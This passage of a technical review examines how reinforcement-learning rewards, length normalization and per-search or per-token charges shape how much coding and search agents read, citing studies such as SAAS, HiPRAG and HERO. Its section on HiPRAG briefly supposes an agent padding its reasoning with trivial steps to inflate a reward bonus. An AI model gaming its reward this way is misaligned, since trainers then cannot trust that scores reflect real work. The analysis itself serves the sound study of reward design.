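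The researchers then compared three conditions on SWE-bench Verified, using a pipeline that chooses the code for the model. GPT-5.2 solved 52.4% of tasks when given the issue and the suspected location of the bug but no supporting code. It solved 53.2% with all the retrieved code and 57.8% with a compressed selection. Two other models showed the same pattern. Without filtering, the extra code raised the solve rate by only 0.8 to 1.6 points, probably because it helped on some tasks and distracted the model on others.

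### A study of 70 multi-file tasks

Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, put a price on the surplus. The July study covers 70 of the 71 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose fixes change at least two files. (The reference patch for the other task failed its own tests.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 received code from the files that the reference patch changes, in one of three forms:

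| What the model received | Tasks solved | Average context (tokens) | Context tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole files | 19 of 70 | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| The code to be edited, plus an outline of the rest | 23 of 70 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| The code to be edited, with most of the rest removed | 25 of 70 | 6,876 | 19,300 |

The last column divides all the context tokens in a condition by the number of tasks solved, so it includes tokens used on failed tasks. Compressed context used roughly a fifth to a quarter as many tokens per solved task as whole files did. The differences in the number of tasks solved could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model did worse without most of the surrounding code.

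An ordinary agent wouldn't get these savings, because Sam-Bodden told the model where to edit. The compressed versions pointed to the right functions, while the whole files did not. An ordinary agent has to find those functions first, but the study leaves out that search and measures only what a model needs to write the fix afterward. The model also had only one attempt at the patch, apart from retries to correct the format, and it couldn't run tests or open other files.

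In a separate test with 45 questions about how classes behave, the model answered 27 correctly from the source code but only 4 from written summaries. An agent that has read a summary may therefore have good reason to open the file as well.

### Rerunning agents that choose their own steps

Removing one result can change everything an agent does afterward. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, tested this on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They deleted each document a search agent had read, one at a time, and let the agent continue from that point. They counted a document as helpful if removing it worsened a combined score for the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns.

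One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The passage couldn't answer the question alone, but the agent needed the name to look up the party. Of 23,322 document readings, 35.7% were like this, useless alone but helpful to the attempt. The share was 27.2% when the researchers judged usefulness with a standard search-ranking score.

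These percentages include documents that improved the next search without changing the answer. They may also include some chance effects, since small random changes can send an agent in a new direction. But the example shows that gold contexts built from the finished patch may omit files that only tell the agent where to look next.

A test that removes gathered material must let the agent choose new actions afterward. *TrajEvolve* (2026) uses a simpler test in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. It removes one step from a successful attempt, replays the other recorded steps unchanged, and calls the removed step necessary if the task then fails. This works for picking up a knife, because the later steps need the knife, but it would make every file read look redundant, because the recorded edits would still apply.

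*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) objects to removal altogether, because it can put the agent in a situation that would not normally arise. It recommends resampling the step, which means letting the agent choose again. Resampling keeps the attempt realistic and is better for finding out whether one particular decision made a difference. Removal is better for finding out whether the agent needed a file, because an agent that opens an essential file nearly every time will usually open it again when the step is resampled, making the file appear not to matter.

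One rerun is not enough to show whether a task required a file, because outcomes can change even when the inputs don't. When Sam-Bodden repeated one condition with identical inputs and the model's randomness set to zero, 6 of the 70 outcomes changed. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time with a file and 60% without it, the standard formula gives about 80 attempts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing eight files separately would take about 720 attempts at a single task, so the method is more practical for testing types of material than individual files.

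### The shortest successful attempt

The estimate that takes the least extra work uses the several attempts at each task that group-relative training already produces. Tang and colleagues take the fewest searches in any successful attempt as their reference for how many the question required. This needs no annotators or special reruns and, unlike a fixed gold context, adjusts to what the model already knows.

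But the shortest success may have been lucky. Suppose an agent answers correctly 30% of the time after two searches and 90% of the time after four. If eight attempts stop after two searches, there is a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. If one does, the reference becomes two searches, and every four-search attempt appears to contain two unnecessary ones, even though those searches triple the success rate. Sampling more attempts makes the problem worse because it gives short attempts more chances to succeed.

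A better reference is the smallest number of searches at which the agent's success rate is close to its best. To find it, the researcher runs the agent many times at each search limit, starting from one. This takes more compute, but it measures how many searches the agent needs to succeed reliably.

### Waste in hindsight and waste in foresight

Under these methods, a read is wasteful if the task turned out not to need it. But the agent had to decide before it knew what the file contained, so the decision to read was wasteful only if the read's net value of information was negative at that point.

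Suppose an agent is about to submit a patch that is correct unless one unread file contains a hidden dependency. There is a 10% chance that it does, in which case the patch fails. If the agent reads the file, it will notice the dependency and fix the patch. Reading costs 2% of the reward for a solved task. The expected rewards are

$$\text{submit now: } 0.90, \qquad \text{read first: } 1 - 0.02 = 0.98$$

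The agent should read the file because, over 100 such tasks, reading it saves 10 patches and uses resources equivalent to 2. But the file is irrelevant in 90 of those tasks, and a measure based on hindsight would count all 90 reads as waste.

Conversely, a read that wasn't worth making can look justified in hindsight. If the chance of a dependency is only 1%, submitting immediately has an expected reward of 0.99, and the read isn't worth making. But in the one case in 100 where the file does contain a dependency, the read will seem to have been necessary.

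In this example, reading is worthwhile whenever the chance of a dependency is above 2%. An agent that follows this rule perfectly could have a precision as low as 2% on such reads. Whether low precision is evidence of excessive reading therefore depends on how much effort a read takes and how much harm it can prevent.

Sometimes an agent can't know that it needs no files until it has searched. Qin and Xie include 50 real issues whose cause lay outside the project, for example in another library or in a user's mistake. The gold context for these issues is empty, so everything an agent reads is waste in hindsight. They tested whether the strength of a search method's best match could be used to identify such issues and return no files. All three methods they tested did worse overall than if they had always returned files, because they also returned nothing for many issues that did need files.

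To estimate waste in foresight, a researcher can test a type of read across many tasks:

1. Choose a type that the agent can recognize before reading, such as files that call the function it has just edited.
2. Find many tasks on which the agent makes that kind of read.
3. Rerun those tasks from just before the read, allowing it in half of the attempts and blocking it in the other half.
4. Compare the loss in success when the read is blocked with the cost of making it.

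If blocking the reads lowers the solve rate by 10 points and making them reduces the reward by 2%, the reads are worthwhile overall, even though the agent finds nothing in most of them. The blocked agent may find the same information elsewhere, so the log should also record what it did instead.

Even if a group of reads helps on average, some of them may be unnecessary. Reading a function's callers might be valuable when there are two and pointless when there are fifty. Splitting the results by facts the agent could see beforehand, such as the number of callers, would show this. The same test also works for comparing an agent before and after training. If the trained agent reads far more callers than the original did, blocking the additional reads shows whether they contribute to its higher score.

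## What a reward on the final result alone teaches

An outcome-only reward trains an agent to read more only if attempts with more reading succeed more often. If wide and narrow reading succeed equally often, the reward favours neither. If long attempts reach their length limit before they finish, it favours reading less. The same reward can therefore lengthen one agent's attempts and shorten another's, as happened in the training runs described earlier.

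### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug eight times. In four attempts it opens three files each, and one of those attempts passes. In the other four it opens seven files each, and three pass.

| Files opened | Passed | Failed | Average reward | Average advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.5 |

Half of the attempts pass, so the group's mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1, and each failing attempt gets −1. The seven-file attempts have an average advantage of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5, and the three-file attempts have an average of (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. The update therefore makes opening seven files more likely, even though the reward doesn't depend on how many files an attempt opens.

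If two attempts pass in each set, both averages are zero, and the update has no net effect on whether the agent opens the four extra files.

A charge for each file would change both results. With a charge of $c$ per file, the two sets in the table have the same average reward when

$$0.75 - 7c = 0.25 - 3c$$

which gives $c = 0.125$. That is a steep price. A passing attempt that opened eight files would earn nothing, the same as an attempt that failed without opening any. When two attempts pass in each set, on the other hand, any charge above zero favours three files. The right charge depends on how much the reading helps, which differs from task to task and makes the penalties that researchers have tested hard to set.

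### Shared credit for useless reads

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the useless reads in a passing attempt get credit too. *LEGO-RL* lists as one of its limitations that a pass-or-fail test result cannot give separate credit to intermediate behaviour, such as recovering from an error.

Over many attempts, much of the false credit cancels. Suppose the agent opens the project's README file in four of the eight attempts, and the file makes no difference to the result. With four passes and four failures, there is a 51% chance that exactly two of the README attempts pass, in which case opening the file gets no net credit. Otherwise, it is equally likely to get credit or blame. The agent may come to open the README more or less often by chance, but the reward doesn't consistently favor either change.

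The same is true of reads that come after the bug is fixed. An agent that opens one more file after its tests pass will usually succeed, so training usually reinforces that read. Training would have reinforced submitting the patch at that point just as much, so the reward doesn't favor either choice.

The credit for useless reads doesn't cancel out when they belong to a useful plan. Suppose the agent starts some attempts by planning to read a whole module, and these attempts succeed more often because one file in the module explains the bug. Training reinforces the whole plan, including reading the irrelevant files. To learn to skip them, the agent would have to try opening only the relevant file, and the reward would not favor that attempt unless reading were penalized or limited.

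### How more reading can lower success

Everything an agent reads takes up space in its context. Cao and colleagues trained their coding agent with a limit of 32,000 tokens and saw agents use up their context by paging through files or retrieving irrelevant code. If each file took 4,000 tokens, reading three files would leave 20,000 for instructions, reasoning, test output and the edit, while reading seven would leave only 4,000.

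In the eight-attempt example, suppose two of the three successful seven-file attempts run out of context and fail. Each set then has one pass, and the advantage of opening seven files disappears. If all three run out, the three-file attempts average +0.38 and the seven-file attempts average −0.38, so training favours reading less.

A cap on turns has a similar effect on an agent that opens one file per turn, but an agent can avoid much of this pressure by making several calls in each turn, as the computer-use agents described earlier did.

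Irrelevant text can also hurt performance when it fits easily in the context window. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.2 solved more tasks with a compressed selection of code than with everything the pipeline had retrieved. If distraction causes more failures than the extra information prevents, an outcome-only reward discourages the extra reading even when there is no limit on how much the agent can read.

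Failed attempts are longer partly because their tasks are harder, so their length tends to overstate this pressure. Song and colleagues also blame the noise that builds up over a long interaction. Group-relative training compares attempts at the same task, so only the noise matters there.

### Attempts that reach a limit

When an agent runs out of turns or tokens before submitting anything, the trainers have to decide what reward to give the attempt. Early in Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ended this way. Offline tests of the unsubmitted patches showed that about 24.3% of these attempts, or roughly 5% of all attempts, had already fixed the bug. Some agents had kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting, and others had written tests too strict for any reasonable patch to pass.

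Scoring all of these attempts as failures would discourage the reads that found the bug along with the needless checking afterward. Three projects chose other rules:

- Cao and colleagues leave cut-off attempts out of the update, although the attempts still count toward the group's average.
- Song and colleagues submit whatever patch exists at the limit and give it half the normal reward if it passes.
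- *LEGO-RL* keeps the full test result. It excludes only attempts that ended in an infrastructure failure or ran out of clock time, which made up 2.4% to 7.1% of attempts depending on the harness.

The table compares the rules using the earlier group, in which one three-file attempt and three seven-file attempts pass. Here, two of the seven-file attempts reach the limit, the one that would have failed and one of the three that would have passed. The push toward seven files is the average advantage of the seven-file attempts minus that of the three-file attempts. The advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, and an attempt left out of the update contributes zero. Without a limit, the push would be 0.50.

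| Rule for cut-off attempts | Push if one of the two has a working patch | Push if neither does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leave out of the update, with a reward of 0 in the average | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Submit for half reward | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Keep the test result | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When neither attempt has a working patch, only leaving them out strengthens the push toward reading more. Cao and colleagues designed the rule to avoid a bias against attempts with more actions, but it also means that training never directly discourages an agent from running out of room.

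The evidence conflicts on whether this rule is safe. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, introduced the rule for agents as "compact filtering". In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, it prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Together AI argues that an agent may fix the bug in its first ten steps and then damage other files at random. If its patch still passes, rewarding the cut-off attempt reinforces the damage too.

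Song and colleagues tried the same rule, and their agent's reward fell until training collapsed. They suggest their result differed because their tasks were harder and their starting model had been fine-tuned on long demonstrations. Training was stable under their half-reward rule, but that rule changed both whether cut-off attempts count and how much reward they receive, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

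The rules also affect when an agent should stop checking. Suppose it can submit a patch now or keep checking until the limit, by which time the patch would certainly be right. Under the half-reward rule, checking to the limit earns 0.5, so the agent should submit now if the patch has more than a 50% chance of passing. If the trainers keep the full test result, checking to the limit earns 1, which is always at least as good as submitting now.

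Golubev and colleagues use a stricter rule. Once an attempt exceeds a set number of steps, its reward falls linearly, losing a full point by the maximum number of turns. An attempt that reaches the maximum therefore earns 0 if its patch passes and −1 if it fails. If both cut-off attempts in the example had failed under this rule, the seven-file attempts would average 0 and the three-file attempts 0.25, so training would favor the three-file attempts instead.

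An agent can adjust to a limit more sensibly if it knows how close the limit is. Song and colleagues add a message after every turn with the current step, the maximum and the number of steps remaining. Cao and colleagues instead warn the agent when its turns or context are about to run out. With such messages, an agent can learn to explore widely at first and submit before the end. An agent that has to estimate its remaining budget from the conversation so far may learn to stop early on every task to be safe. Neither project reports the effect of the messages separately, and a habit that depends on a countdown may not carry over to a harness without one.

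### Dividing the loss by length

The formula that turns advantages into parameter changes can affect length even when the reward doesn't. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens in each attempt, so each token receives the attempt's advantage divided by the attempt's length:

$$\text{push on each token} \propto \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$ and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* showed that this favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among incorrect ones.

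Suppose an agent's attempt has gone wrong and will fail, with an advantage of −1, whether the agent stops after writing 10,000 tokens or keeps searching until it has written 40,000. Each token gets a penalty of 1/10,000 if the agent stops and 1/40,000 if it continues. Training therefore discourages the decision to stop four times as strongly as the decision to continue, so the agent learns to keep searching when an attempt is failing.

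If the attempt will succeed either way, the same arithmetic favours stopping. Without the division, every token gets the same push, so neither choice is favoured in either situation.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports the expected pattern in a small model trained with this averaging, whose incorrect responses tended to be longer than its correct ones. That result and the earlier Dr. GRPO experiment both concern written reasoning. For an agent, the length used in the averaging usually excludes tool output, so opening a large file dilutes the penalty no more than opening a small one. The reasoning an agent writes around its tool calls dilutes the penalty much more than opening a file does.

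Training code can divide by an attempt's length without anyone having chosen to do so. PPO's formula has no such term, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined. Cao and colleagues removed the division, while Song and colleagues and Together AI divide by a fixed constant instead. Golubev and colleagues weight every token in a batch equally, which gives longer attempts more total influence.

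*LEGO-RL* and Mehta and colleagues' training run at Surge AI both used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that measures how far the model has changed over a whole response instead of token by token. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that GSPO keeps GRPO's division by length and can strengthen its effect. Like GRPO, GSPO ignores samples on which the model has already changed too much, but it discards whole responses at a time. With commonly used settings, it discards more failures than successes, so successes dominate the update, and among them the division by length favours short ones.

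In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images wrote longer responses under GRPO and shorter ones under GSPO, with everything else the same. But when they added harder mathematics problems to the GSPO run, responses grew longer, apparently because the benefit of longer reasoning on those problems outweighed the bias in the formula. The coding runs also show that the formula doesn't determine whether responses get longer or shorter, since attempts grew longer in *LEGO-RL* and shorter in Surge's run.

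### When to expect growth or decline

These pressures combine into a simple condition. Let $s(n)$ be the agent's chance of success after opening $n$ files, provided it finishes, and let $f(n)$ be its chance of finishing within the limits. The reward favours opening one more file when

$$s(n+1)\,f(n+1) > s(n)\,f(n)$$

Suppose reading another file raises $s$ from 0.60 to 0.66. If the limits are loose and $f$ falls only from 0.95 to 0.94, overall success rises from 57% to 62%, and training favours reading the file. If the limits are tight and $f$ falls to 0.80, overall success drops to 53%, and training discourages reading the file even though it contains useful information.

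An agent is therefore likely to take more turns as it trains if it tends to act too soon and has plenty of room for more turns. Song and colleagues' agent fits this description. When they raised its turn limit at test time from 25 to 150, it solved many more tasks, though it gained little beyond about 125 turns. During reinforcement learning, its average rose to 111 turns.

Attempts are likely to get shorter when many already reach a limit, or when a capable model reads so much that more text mainly distracts it. The search agents whose attempts got shorter were the ones that started with the longest attempts. Kimi's attempts in Surge's run might have gotten shorter for the same reason, but its step counts don't show whether it had been reading too much.

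If extra reading neither helps nor hurts, there is no reason to expect the reward to change how much an agent reads. But an agent trains on many tasks at once. If wide reading helps on a third of them and makes no difference on the rest, training on the first group increases reading and training on the second does not reduce it. The agent will then read widely on both kinds of task unless it learns to tell them apart, which an outcome-only reward does not encourage. This would explain why the outcome-trained agents in Tang and colleagues' experiment searched even when they could have answered from memory.

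An agent can also keep reading more than it needs after it learns to solve a task. Once it succeeds in all eight attempts, every advantage is zero, even if it opened three files in some attempts and seven in others. In *LEGO-RL*'s OpenHands run, the share of groups with eight identical results rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the last, because the agent solved more tasks in all eight attempts. A habit of opening too many files could form while a task is still difficult and then remain, because the task produces no updates once the agent solves it every time.

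A trainer can check which way the reward is pushing from the attempts that training already produces. For each group of $G$ attempts, with $n_i$ files opened in attempt $i$ and a group average of $\bar{n}$, calculate

$$k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(n_i - \bar{n})$$

In the opening example, $k$ is 1. It is 0 when two attempts pass in each set, and negative when the attempts that read less do better. Single groups are noisy, so $k$ should be averaged over several hundred tasks, preferably split by how often the agent solves them. The calculation should use the advantages that enter the update, with zeros for attempts left out of it. A positive average doesn't prove that the extra files caused the successes, but the update responds to the association either way.

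## Charging the agent for each search

A search agent rewarded only for its final result has no reason to skip unnecessary searches. The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward each time the agent searches. When Tang and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell below that of outcome-only training, and the training run collapsed around step 250. Later methods penalize searches more selectively, and some have cut searches or tokens by a third or more with little or no loss of accuracy.

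### Why a fixed charge can fail

In the collapsed run, the number of searches dropped sharply along with accuracy, which suggests that the agent had stopped making searches it needed. A uniform charge depends only on the number of searches in an attempt, so an agent avoids the same charge whether it skips a search because it knows the answer or skips it and guesses.

When the agent can't yet answer a question, the charge encourages it to guess without searching. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard question are wrong, but four made three searches each and the other four made none. With a charge of 0.05 per search, the attempts that searched get a reward of −0.15 and the guesses get 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the attempts that searched an advantage of −1 and the guesses +1, the same as if the guesses had been right.

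The right number of searches also changes during training. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the share of questions the model could answer without searching nearly doubled between steps 100 and 300. A charge that suits the model at step 300 would therefore discourage searches it still needed at step 100.

Some simple charges may still work, despite the one collapsed run. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reports that a moderate charge for tool use improved performance and only an overly large one reduced accuracy, although its method weakens the charge while accuracy is low. *DLER* (2025), which studies the length of written reasoning, attributes lost accuracy to the training algorithm rather than the charge. With a better algorithm, even giving zero reward to every response over a fixed length worked well. The hard-question example partly supports this, because the advantages would be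 only ±0.075 without the division by the standard deviation.

### How SAAS sets the charge

SAAS, Tang and colleagues' own method, estimates whether the current model needs to search for each question and charges accordingly:

1. The model attempts the question four times with the search tool and four times without it.
2. If at least two of the attempts without search are correct, the question goes into the "no search" class. If none of them is correct but at least one attempt with search is, it goes into "need search". All other questions are "undetermined".
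3. On a no-search question, every search costs 0.05. On a need-search question, only searches beyond the fewest in any correct attempt cost 0.05. Searches on undetermined questions are free.
4. An attempt pays the charge only if its answer is fully correct.

The agent first trains without charges so that it can learn to use the search tool. The charges start when its performance on validation questions stops improving.

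For a correct answer to a need-search question, the reward is

$$R = 1 - 0.05 \times \max(0,\, N - N_{\min})$$

where $N$ is the number of searches in the attempt and $N_{\min}$ is the fewest in any correct attempt. If the fewest is 2 and an attempt used 5, the charge is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 and the attempt earns 0.85. On a no-search question, the same attempt would pay for all five searches and earn 0.75.

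The effect of that 0.15 depends on the other attempts. SAAS calculates advantages separately for the four attempts with search and the four without. Suppose that, of the four with search, one is correct after two searches, one is correct after five, and two are wrong. The two-search attempt gets an advantage of +1.15, and the five-search attempt still gets +0.83. If all four are correct, two after two searches and two after five, the two-search attempts get +1 and the five-search attempts get −1. The charge therefore matters most on questions that the agent already answers reliably.

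### Charging only correct answers

Charging only correct answers protects searches on hard questions. The table uses invented success rates to compare two searches with none, at 0.05 per search:

| Question | Chance correct with no search | Chance correct after two searches | Expected reward for searching, all attempts pay | Expected reward for searching, only correct attempts pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
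| Known fact | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Hard | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Under both rules, the agent should answer the known fact from memory and search for the ordinary question. Searching makes a correct answer to the hard question five times as likely, but the agent does better by guessing if the rule penalizes searches even when the answer is wrong.

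Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, apply the same condition to web agents with a much steeper charge. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{(N - N_{\min})/N_{\min}}}$$

where $N$ now counts all tool calls, and by a similar factor for the tokens the model writes. With a minimum of 2 and 5 calls used, the factor for calls is 0.36, while SAAS would leave 0.85 of the reward. Accuracy still rose. Starting from a fine-tuned version of Tongyi DeepResearch, reinforcement learning with this reward cut the average number of tool-call rounds on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, from 21.8 to 10.6. The share of correct answers rose from 66.0% to 70.9%.

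When Xie and colleagues trained another model without the correctness condition, it averaged 0.07 rounds per question on GAIA with 13.6% accuracy, compared with 20.1 rounds and 69.9% under the full reward. This looks like a collapse similar to the one Tang and colleagues saw, but the test was more extreme because correctness enters the reward only as a multiplier, so removing it also removed any reward for a right answer.

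### What SAAS gained and lost

Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with two earlier methods, Search-R1 and the one that Wu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *HiPRAG* (2025), and with their own outcome-only training. The figures are averages over seven sets of questions, for Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy, 3B | Searches per question, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Searches per question, 7B |
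| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| Outcome-only training | 46.5% | 2.26 | 50.2% | 2.94 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

With the 3B model, SAAS was more accurate than both earlier methods and made fewer searches. With the 7B model, it made less than half as many searches as HiPRAG but was 1.1 points less accurate.

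The comparison with the outcome-only row gives the best estimate of the charge's effect. SAAS lowered accuracy by 0.7 points with the 3B model and 1.5 points with the 7B model, while cutting searches by 50% and 67%, respectively. With a third model, Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by 0.8 points and searches fell by 43%.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how heavily a search is penalized. The 7B model gave up 0.015 correct answers per question and saved 1.97 searches, which are worth about 0.10 at SAAS's own penalty of 0.05 per search. The trade was clearly worthwhile by that standard, but it would not be for a user who considers a wrong answer more than about 130 times as bad as a search.

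After SAAS training, the 7B model still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with all of them after outcome-only training. Redundant searches fell from 15.4% to 6.3% of its total.

Two tests with the 3B model suggest that the timing of the charges and of the question classification matters. Applying the charges from the start reduced accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. Accuracy fell to 42.8% when the questions were classified only once, before training, instead of being reclassified as the model improved.

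The threshold of two correct attempts for classifying a question as no-search is harder to assess. A threshold of one lowered accuracy to 43.1%, as one might expect if a single lucky guess can cause every search on a question to be penalized. But thresholds of three and four also lowered it, to 43.7% and 43.0%, even though they classified fewer questions as no-search. Some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

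### HiPRAG's bonus for well-judged steps

HiPRAG gives the agent a bonus for the share of steps in which it correctly chose whether to search, but only if the final answer and the format are both correct. Tang and colleagues instead describe HiPRAG as penalizing unnecessary searches.

The agent writes its reasoning as separate steps, and each step either uses a search or relies on memory. To check a search step, the trainers give the model the same query without the search tool. If a judge finds that the model's answer matches the step's conclusion, the search was unnecessary. Another model checks memory steps for errors. A wrong step counts as "under-search", meaning the agent should have searched.

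For a correct, well-formatted answer, the reward is

$$R = 1 + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{well-judged steps}}{\text{all steps}}$$

A four-step attempt with one unnecessary search earns a reward of 1.3 instead of 1.4. Needed searches don't reduce the reward, however many the agent makes. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2, whatever steps the agent took. Because the bonus depends on the share of correct steps, an agent could in principle raise it by adding trivial memory steps. In this example, four correct but pointless ones would raise the share from 3/4 to 7/8.

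Wu and colleagues also trained versions of a 3B model that checked only one kind of step:

| Steps checked | Correct answers | Searches that were unnecessary | Memory steps that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (no bonus) | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Searches only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Memory steps only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Checking only the searches made the agent too reluctant to search and slightly less accurate than the version with no bonus. Most of the accuracy gain came from checking the steps where the agent relied on memory. HiPRAG is therefore better evidence for discouraging bad guesses than for discouraging searches.

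Accuracy also depended on the size of the bonus. It was 59.6% with a maximum bonus of 0.2, 64.1% with 0.4 and 62.5% with 0.6. Wu and colleagues explain that with a large bonus, the update depends mostly on differences among correct attempts, which favours short, cautious plans over steps that might fix an error.

HiPRAG's headline result is a fall in unnecessary searches from over 27% in earlier work to 2.3%. The same 7B model trained in the same way without the bonus had a rate of 5.2%. Tang and colleagues found a rate of 19.5% for HiPRAG with a 7B model, perhaps partly because they compared the model's unaided answer with the retrieved documents instead of with the step's conclusion.

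Some trainers have the opposite problem and reward agents for searching more. *LexiHorizon* (2026) raises the reward for a correct answer by 0.5% for each tool call, up to 30 calls. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty of 0.1 for stopping before a minimum number of calls. The *LexiHorizon* bonus is safer than a flat reward per call because a wrong answer doesn't earn it, but an agent with a correct answer still gets a higher reward for making a needless thirtieth call than for stopping at 29.

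### Charges for coding agents

A coding agent can rarely repair a project without opening it, so comparing attempts with and without search, as SAAS does, would reveal little about the agent. Trainers of coding agents instead penalize the use of tokens, tool calls or turns, and most set the penalty by comparing attempts or by exempting a certain amount of use.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, start charging for a task only when the agent solves it more than 60% of the time. Their method, HERO, gives token use a weight of

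$$w = 0.3 \times \frac{p - 0.6}{0.4}$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts in the group that pass, and a weight of zero if $p$ is 0.6 or less. With six passes in eight attempts, the weight is about 0.11. With eight, it is 0.3. HERO compares each attempt's token use with the median for attempts that had the same result, so it doesn't mistake failure for inefficiency. It also never gives a passing attempt a negative advantage or a failing one a positive advantage.

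HERO's charge is strongest when every attempt passes, the case in which outcome-only training produces no update.

Li and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 640 tasks in Claude Code. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the tokens used per task:

| Model | Before training | GRPO, no charge | HERO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 32.8%, 4.5M | 37.4%, 6.8M | 40.0%, 4.5M |
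| 9B | 45.0%, 4.5M | 47.0%, 5.9M | 49.2%, 3.5M |
| 35B | 57.2%, 2.9M | 59.2%, 5.2M | 60.6%, 2.7M |

Ordinary training raised token use for every model. HERO removed that increase, and models trained with it solved more tasks. Besides applying a penalty to whole attempts, HERO differs from ordinary training by penalizing the turns in which the model's output was most predictable, because those turns more often contained repeated calls, excessive exploration or faulty commands.

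The results don't show whether the agents read less, and HERO's way of counting tokens could discourage early reading in particular. HERO counts input tokens again at every turn, so a file adds more to the total the earlier the agent opens it. An agent could lower its total by editing first and reading later.

In *FrogNano*, by contrast, tool output is free. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), who trained this 4-billion-parameter coding agent at Microsoft and describe it in *FrogNano*, charge only for tokens that the model writes. A successful attempt earns

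$$R = 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens written, $N$ is a free allowance and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the charge. Attempts within the allowance earn 1. The researchers added the charge in the third of five rounds of training because reasoning had grown long, and they saw no noticeable loss of performance. Since a command to open a file takes few tokens to write, this charge falls mostly on thinking and barely discourages reading.

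Cursor charges for almost everything in Composer 2: thinking, tool output, the final message, tool calls and turns. If $x$ is the weighted total, the charge is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $k$ and $q$ control how quickly the curve flattens. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, going from 3 units of effort to 8 costs 2, while going from 99 to 104 costs only about 0.5. The agent thus has a strong reason to be brief on easy tasks and less reason to cut an investigation short once it is under way. Cursor found that such charges taught the model to make several tool calls in parallel.

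Other trainers discourage some of that batching. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes penalties for repeated calls to the same tool in one round and for too many parallel calls. An agent that needs three files may then do better by opening them over three turns.

People seem to mind extra turns more than extra tool calls. *RideWay* (2026) estimates from human preferences that an excess turn should be penalized about twice as much as an excess tool call. In 22 held-out comparisons where only the number of calls differed, people's votes split evenly. These preferences concern the user's experience, though, and a company paying for search requests might penalize calls quite differently.

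Another way to protect useful reads is to allow some exploration without penalty. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes only the tool calls above a limit that grows with the task. If the reference solution takes four calls, the agent can make six without penalty. Without this allowance, the method would penalize legitimate information gathering on complex tasks.

### Signs of a badly set charge

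**A sudden fall in searches** is the easiest sign to see, but it is a warning only if accuracy also drops and doesn't recover. In SAAS's successful run with the 3B model, searches per question fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0 when the charges began, while the answer score dipped slightly and then held steady. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that visual agents almost stopped using their tools under ordinary reinforcement learning while their accuracy improved.

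**More confident wrong answers** appear when an agent replaces searches with guesses. The share of memory steps that are wrong measures this directly, and it rose in HiPRAG's searches-only version. A trainer can also rerun the questions that the agent got wrong without searching, this time requiring at least one search. If many of the answers become correct, the search penalty is too high. *ExpThink* (2026) shows an extreme case in written reasoning. When long correct answers received zero reward, the same as wrong ones, a small model learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong.

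**When accuracy falls first on hard questions**, the loss is easy to miss in an average. Compared with outcome-only training, the 7B SAAS model lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, which all require multi-step reasoning. It lost at most 0.6 points on the three single-step question sets. Its average number of searches on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 3.86 to 1.18, which leaves little room to look up one fact and then use it to find another.

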